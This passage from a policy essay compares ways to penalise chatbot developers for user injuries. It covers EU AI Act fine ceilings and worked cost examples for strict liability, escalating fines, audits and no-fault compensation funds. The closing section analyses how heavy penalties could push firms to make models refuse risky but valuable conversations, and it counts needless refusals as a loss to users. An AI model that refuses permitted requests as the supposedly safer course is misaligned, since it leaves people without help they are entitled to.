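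### The AI Act's version

The EU's AI Act follows the GDPR in capping fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 covers fines by national authorities. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The last column shows the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

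| Breach | Ceiling | At $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% | $1.4 billion |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% | $600 million |
| Misleading information to authorities (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% | $200 million |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% | $600 million |

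For such a company, the 3% ceiling is 600 times California's $1 million cap. Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to developers that fail to report a serious incident, ignore a request for information or refuse the Commission access to a model. Under Article 99, small companies and startups face whichever of the two sums is *lower*. For a startup with a turnover of €2 million, that cuts the top ceiling from €35 million to €140,000.

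Like the GDPR's fines, the EU AI Act's fines punish breaches of duties. The duties most closely tied to harm are the bans on certain practices. These include manipulating people, or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator could apply that ban to a chatbot that drew vulnerable teenagers towards self-harm. Because harm need only be reasonably likely, the regulator would not have to prove that a particular teenager would otherwise have been safe.

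The factors for setting fines in Article 99 of the EU AI Act closely resemble the GDPR's. Both lists include the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, negligence and cooperation, but Article 99 doesn't list previous infringements separately. A regulator could still treat a bad record as one of the "other" aggravating factors and raise the fine, but the law doesn't require regulators to consider the record.

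Enforcement has barely begun. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the fines under Article 99 since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have published a fine under either article by early December. The Commission may be quicker than the Irish regulator, since it deals with only a handful of large developers and can request documents from them directly. But developers can challenge its fines at the Court of Justice, so the first payment could still be years away.

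## The three designs applied to the same firm

Fines under the GDPR and the AI Act depend on a regulator's judgement, so a developer can't calculate in advance how much a safer chatbot would save it. The saving is easy to calculate under per-incident pricing, strict liability or recidivism-based escalation, given a few numbers. The numbers below are invented.

### One firm and one safeguard

A firm handles 10 billion conversations a year, and one in 100 million causes a serious injury, so its conversations cause 100 injuries a year. Each injury does $1 million of harm. Victims can prove 5% of cases, so the firm expects five proven cases a year. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve the injuries and prevent $50 million of harm a year, so the firm ought to buy it.

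A proof probability of 5% is a plausible guess. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of recorded AI incidents, found that compensation followed in 65 of them, or 6.13%. The share for all harms may be lower, because an incident has to attract attention to be recorded.

Under strict liability with ordinary damages, the firm pays $1 million for each proven injury. A fixed price of $1 million per proven injury has the same effect, because every injury in this example does the same harm. The full multiplier of 20 raises the fixed price to $20 million per proven injury.

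The escalating schedule charges $1 million for the first proven case in a year and $3 million for each later one, and the record clears every January. The one-to-three ratio comes from New York's RAISE Act, which punishes failures to publish and report, not injuries. Let λ be the number of proven cases the firm expects in a year. If cases are independent, it has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−λ). Charging $3 million for every case would overcharge the first by $2 million, so the expected cost in millions of dollars is:

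3λ − 2(1 − e^(−λ))

Without the safeguard, λ = 5: 15 − 1.99 = 13.01

With the safeguard, λ = 2.5: 7.5 − 1.84 = 5.66

| Design | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | With it | Saving | Worth $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages for proven harm | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $20 million per proven injury | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
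| $1 million, then $3 million | $13.0 million | $5.7 million | $7.35 million | No |

Only the $20 million price makes the safeguard worth buying. The *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. Unless it also helped victims prove their cases, it would leave this firm in the first row.

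The escalating schedule would persuade the firm to adopt the safeguard if the penalties were a little over four times as high, at $4.1 million for the first case and $12.3 million for each later one. For the total to match the $100 million of harm, the penalties would have to be about $7.7 million and $23 million. The safeguard would then save the firm $56 million, more than the harm it prevents. The firm pays the lower first-case penalty almost every year, whether or not it is careful, so the penalties for later cases have to exceed the harm per case to make up the difference.

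### A smaller and more dangerous firm

A second firm handles a hundredth as many conversations as the large firm, but each one is twice as likely to cause an injury as a conversation at the large firm without the safeguard. The second firm causes two injuries a year and averages 0.1 proven cases, so it would have two or more proven cases in the same year about once in two centuries. With the safeguard, the large firm is a quarter as likely as the second firm to cause an injury in any one conversation, yet it has two or more proven cases in about 71% of years.

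Suppose the safeguard costs the small firm $300,000, the same per conversation, and again halves the injuries. It would prevent one injury a year, worth $1 million. It would reduce the firm's expected annual payments by $50,000 under ordinary damages, $1 million under the $20 million price and $57,000 under the escalating schedule. The threat of a higher second penalty therefore adds only $7,000 a year to the firm's incentive to buy the safeguard. Under the escalating schedule, the small firm would also pay an average of about $55,000 for each injury it causes, compared with $113,000 for the large firm that bought the safeguard.

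### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how many millions of dollars the large firm saves by buying the safeguard when one assumption changes. The firm buys it if the saving is at least $30 million.

| Assumption | Ordinary damages | $20 million each | $1 million, then $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 | 50 | 7.35 |
| 2% of injuries proven | 1 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 20% of injuries proven | 10 | 200 | 30 |
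| Firm has only $40 million | 2.5 | 6.4 | 7.35 |
| Five false findings a year | 2.5 | 50 | 7.5 |

The $20 million price works if victims can prove at least 3% of injuries. The escalating schedule requires about 20%, and ordinary damages require 60%. So the best design depends largely on how good the evidence is. At 20%, the $20 million price is four times as high as it needs to be, and the modest escalating schedule is just enough. At 60%, ordinary damages are the best choice, because nobody has to estimate the proof probability. At the low rates that seem likely for chatbots, only a large multiplier works, and it has to be roughly right. If the regulator assumes a 5% rate when setting the price and the true rate is 2%, the firm does not buy.

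If the firm has only $40 million, it can pay two penalties of $20 million. The escalating schedule then gives it slightly more reason to be careful than the $20 million price does, though neither is enough. The $20 million price would be enough only if the firm had about $92 million to lose.

False findings barely change the saving, because the safeguard does not prevent them, but they do raise the firm's total bill. Suppose the firm earns $150 million a year before safety costs and penalties. After buying the safeguard and paying $50 million for injuries it really caused, it keeps $70 million. Five false findings at $20 million each would turn that into a $30 million loss, and the firm would close a service worth having. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' errors discourage innovation in this way, and that society may benefit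 from finding out in advance how risky firms are and setting safety standards accordingly.

Escalation does little to protect the large firm from false findings. The firm has nearly always had its low-penalty first case already, so each false finding costs it about $3 million. The small firm would usually pay $1 million.

### Combining liability with a safety rule

A regulator could order firms to install the safeguard. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares such rules with liability. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the range across all firms and must set one standard for everybody, so safe firms spend too much on safety and dangerous firms spend too little. Liability lets each firm choose according to its own risk, but the incentive is too weak if victims may not sue or the firm may not be able to pay.

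Shavell worked through an example in the 1983 working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. An accident could cost anything from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the firm. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. The results under liability depend on how much the firms own and how often victims sue:

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if used together |
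|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When lawsuits are likely, the more dangerous firms will spend more than the required minimum to avoid damages, so the regulator can set a lower standard, which saves the safest firms money. Combining the standard with liability is then better than using either alone. At a 50% chance of a lawsuit, no firm spends more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing.

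The large AI firm faces a 5% chance of having to pay damages for harm it causes. Using liability together with a rule is sure to help when the most dangerous firm's expected damages exceed the average firm's harm. At 5%, that firm would have to threaten more than 20 times the average harm. Ordinary lawsuits would therefore probably add little to a good rule, apart from compensating the five people who win. Multiplying damages by 20, or having much better evidence, would make liability useful again.

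If the safeguard costs $30 million whatever the size of the firm, a uniform rule requiring it would make the small firm spend $30 million a year to prevent one injury. It would be better to require measures that are cheap for every firm, such as keeping logs and testing crisis replies, and let each firm decide whether to buy the expensive safeguard based on the size of the penalty it faces.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one, largely because of the same problems of proof and limited assets, but they would keep both. Courts can judge each case as the technology changes, many courts are harder for lobbyists to influence than one agency, and a firm that has obeyed every rule can usually still be held liable for carelessness, which gives it a reason to do more than the minimum.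 Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a children's advocacy group, combines regulation and lawsuits. It requires companies to design out features likely to harm minors and treats chatbots as products so that injured users can sue.

### A schedule in three parts

The weakness of the $20 million price is that it relies on five court cases a year to measure 100 injuries. An audit could supply many more observations. Suppose one bad reply in 10,000 causes a serious injury. The large firm's 100 injuries then imply a million bad replies a year, or one in every 10,000 conversations. Each bad reply does $100 of harm on average. An auditor who read a random sample of two million conversations would find about 200 bad replies, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14% in most years. At a minute per conversation, the reading would take about 17 people working full-time.

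The base charge would be $100 for each bad reply estimated from the audit, or about $100 million in total. With the safeguard it would be $50 million, provided the safeguard halves the bad replies as well as the injuries. No victim would have to prove anything. A careful firm that had an unlucky sample one year would probably make the money back in another, because the charge rises in proportion to the estimate and has no threshold.

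The small firm pays the same price per unit of harm, which was not possible under the escalating schedule. But the cost of an audit depends on the precision required, not the firm's size. An equally precise audit of the small firm would need a million conversations, which is half the work of the large firm's audit for a fiftieth of the harm. One person could review a sample of 100,000 in less than a year, but the estimate would often be off by a fifth or more. Such errors are tolerable if they cancel out over the years.

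Escalation would then apply only to a fault that continues after notice. Suppose one kind of bad reply does $40 million of harm a year and auditors recognise only half of the cases. The firm pays $20 million, so it won't spend $30 million on a fix. If the auditor describes the fault in writing, gives the firm 60 days and then doubles the charge for that fault alone, the firm faces $40 million and buys the fix. If a patch removes 99% of the fault, the firm pays double only on the remaining 1%, so nobody has to rule on whether the patch worked. The hardest part of the scheme is that auditors would still have to agree on which bad replies belong to which fault.

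Strict liability would cover severe injuries. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, points out that some car insurance systems work similarly, letting accident victims collect from insurance without proving fault but also sue if their injuries are bad enough. For AI, the lawsuits would also help check the audit, because repeated proven injuries from a firm with an excellent audit score would suggest that the auditors were looking for the wrong thing.

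### Who pays into a no-fault fund

Under any of the three original designs, 95 of the 100 people the firm injures receive nothing. The base charge could finance a no-fault fund for them, like the American one for vaccine injuries. If the injury is as common among non-users as in the earlier example, with a relative risk of 1.3, about 430 users suffer it each year, and nobody can tell which 100 of them the firm injured. After the five winning claimants receive a total of $5 million, the remaining $95 million would give each of the other injured users about $220,000.

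The published proposals differ mainly in who pays, which determines whether the fund gives firms any reason to be careful. In *Sharing the Costs of Artificial Intelligence*, Yoshikawa proposes copying New Zealand's accident scheme. The proposed scheme would cover all accidental personal injuries, draw on general taxes and abolish the right to sue. The large firm would save nothing by buying the safeguard, so safety would depend entirely on regulation, which Yoshikawa also wants.

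Erdélyi and Erdélyi, in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, describe an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Tracy Pearl for victims of self-driving car crashes. Buyers and sellers of the cars would both pay a sales tax into a fund, and victims who accepted money from it would give up their lawsuits. The tax would not fall when a car became safer, but manufacturers would have to share data and join programmes to improve their designs.

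Erdélyi and Erdélyi model their fund on the deposit guarantee schemes that repay customers when a bank fails. AI firms would have to join, because under a voluntary scheme the safest would leave and the rest would face rising contributions. Firms would pay in advance, and riskier firms would pay more. If contributions matched risk exactly, the large firm would save the full $50 million. The fund would need the audit to measure that risk.

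Under the fixed benefits in Logue's scheme, the amount the safeguard saves the firm depends on how many people claim and how much they receive. If the average benefit were $700,000, about 86% of the injured would have to claim for the safeguard to save the firm $30 million.

Haykel warns that nobody yet has the claims data needed to set contributions. He suggests starting with narrow cases, such as financial agents that make unauthorised payments above a minimum amount. That seems sensible, since it is far easier to trace a loss and its cause in a bank record than to tell from a transcript why somebody died.

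He also describes the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, an American fund that pays victims when the company responsible can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from that company. A similar fund could pay people harmed by an AI agent before its owner is identified. It would also help people with claims against a bankrupt developer, although it would recover little and other firms would end up paying.

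Governments could contribute too. Tran doubts that public money should underwrite private AI risk where the technology does not clearly provide a public good, as vaccination does. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would require developers to buy private liability insurance, have an industry pool absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and limit the federal government to reinsuring extreme losses. Private insurance and the industry pool would cover the 100 injuries in the example.

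Frontier AI companies could also own their insurer jointly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer of this kind, which would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Members would have a reason to be strict because they would share the cost of a careless competitor. They might also be tempted to go easy on one another, or to set standards that a newcomer could not meet.

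Such an insurer might help where commercial insurers exclude AI risks, though specialists and start-ups are also entering the market, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. But insurance covers only what the firm can be held liable for, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses. If victims can prove 5% of injuries, an insurer that covers ordinary damages expects to pay $5 million a year and has little reason to insist on a $30 million safeguard. The same paper argues that no-fault rules generally complement regulation by insurers. They would here, because an insurer that had to pay for most injuries would have more reason to insist on the safeguard.

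### Cost, double punishment and retreat

Firms will pass on much of the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms, which build products on it. In the model, moving liability for accidents from those firms to the supplier changes neither safety investment nor anybody's profits, because the supplier charges higher access fees. This suggests that moving the same liability along the supply chain would do little, but it doesn't rule out an effect from a penalty for harm nobody was paying for.

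In the example, the safeguard and the remaining charge come to $80 million a year, or 0.8 cents per conversation. Someone who has 100 conversations a month would cost the firm an extra 80 cents a month, which a paying customer would hardly notice. A free service might have to show more advertising or set tighter limits. The auditors' wages are an additional cost, and unlike court costs, they must be paid even in years when nobody is hurt. Shavell notes this general advantage of liability, and it is larger for rarer harms.

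A firm could also pay twice for the same injury, once through the audit and again in court. For $100 million of harm, its expected total would be $105 million at a proof probability of 5%, which hardly matters, but $160 million at 60%. The law could let the firm subtract the damages it has paid from its base charge. Losing a lawsuit would then cost it only legal fees, so it would have less reason to delete transcripts or fight families for years. But a full deduction would make the firm's incentive depend entirely on the audit, and Van der Merwe and colleagues value damages on top of regulatory penalties because regulators may fail to detect violations. A reasonable compromise is to allow the deduction only for kinds of injury that the audit measures. Penalties from several governments for the same conduct would need a similar credit, which American states have no obvious way to give one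 another.

Haykel also discusses reducing firms' liability in exchange for good behaviour, as in SB 813, a 2025 California bill that relied on private auditors. Complete immunity for audited firms would avoid double payment, but he warns that audit methods are still too unsettled to justify it. He suggests milder versions, such as a cap on damages or immunity only from customers' lawsuits, so that injured strangers could still sue.

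The hardest objection is that firms will withdraw from useful services. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that unclear liability rules could make models refuse complex or sensitive topics. Clear rules can have the same effect if they are strong enough. Suppose that the riskiest 1% of the large firm's conversations, 100 million of them, cause half of its injuries. The firm earns 10 cents from each, and each is worth another dollar to the user. With a charge equal to the harm, the firm compares:

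Buy the safeguard: $50 million saved − $30 million = $20 million gained

Refuse those conversations: $50 million saved − $10 million of lost income = $40 million gained

The firm refuses to serve these users, who lose $100 million of value, and the public avoids $50 million of harm. Under ordinary damages or the escalating schedule, refusing would save the firm less than the $10 million it costs, so the firm would keep serving them without the safeguard. Only one of the three designs has penalties large enough to make the safeguard worthwhile for the firm, and those penalties also make it refuse these users.

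The audit is a partial remedy, because auditors can count needless refusals as well as dangerous replies. A charge of more than 20 cents for each needless refusal would make the safeguard the better choice again. But auditors would have to tell needless refusals from wise ones, and they could not see the users who stopped asking.
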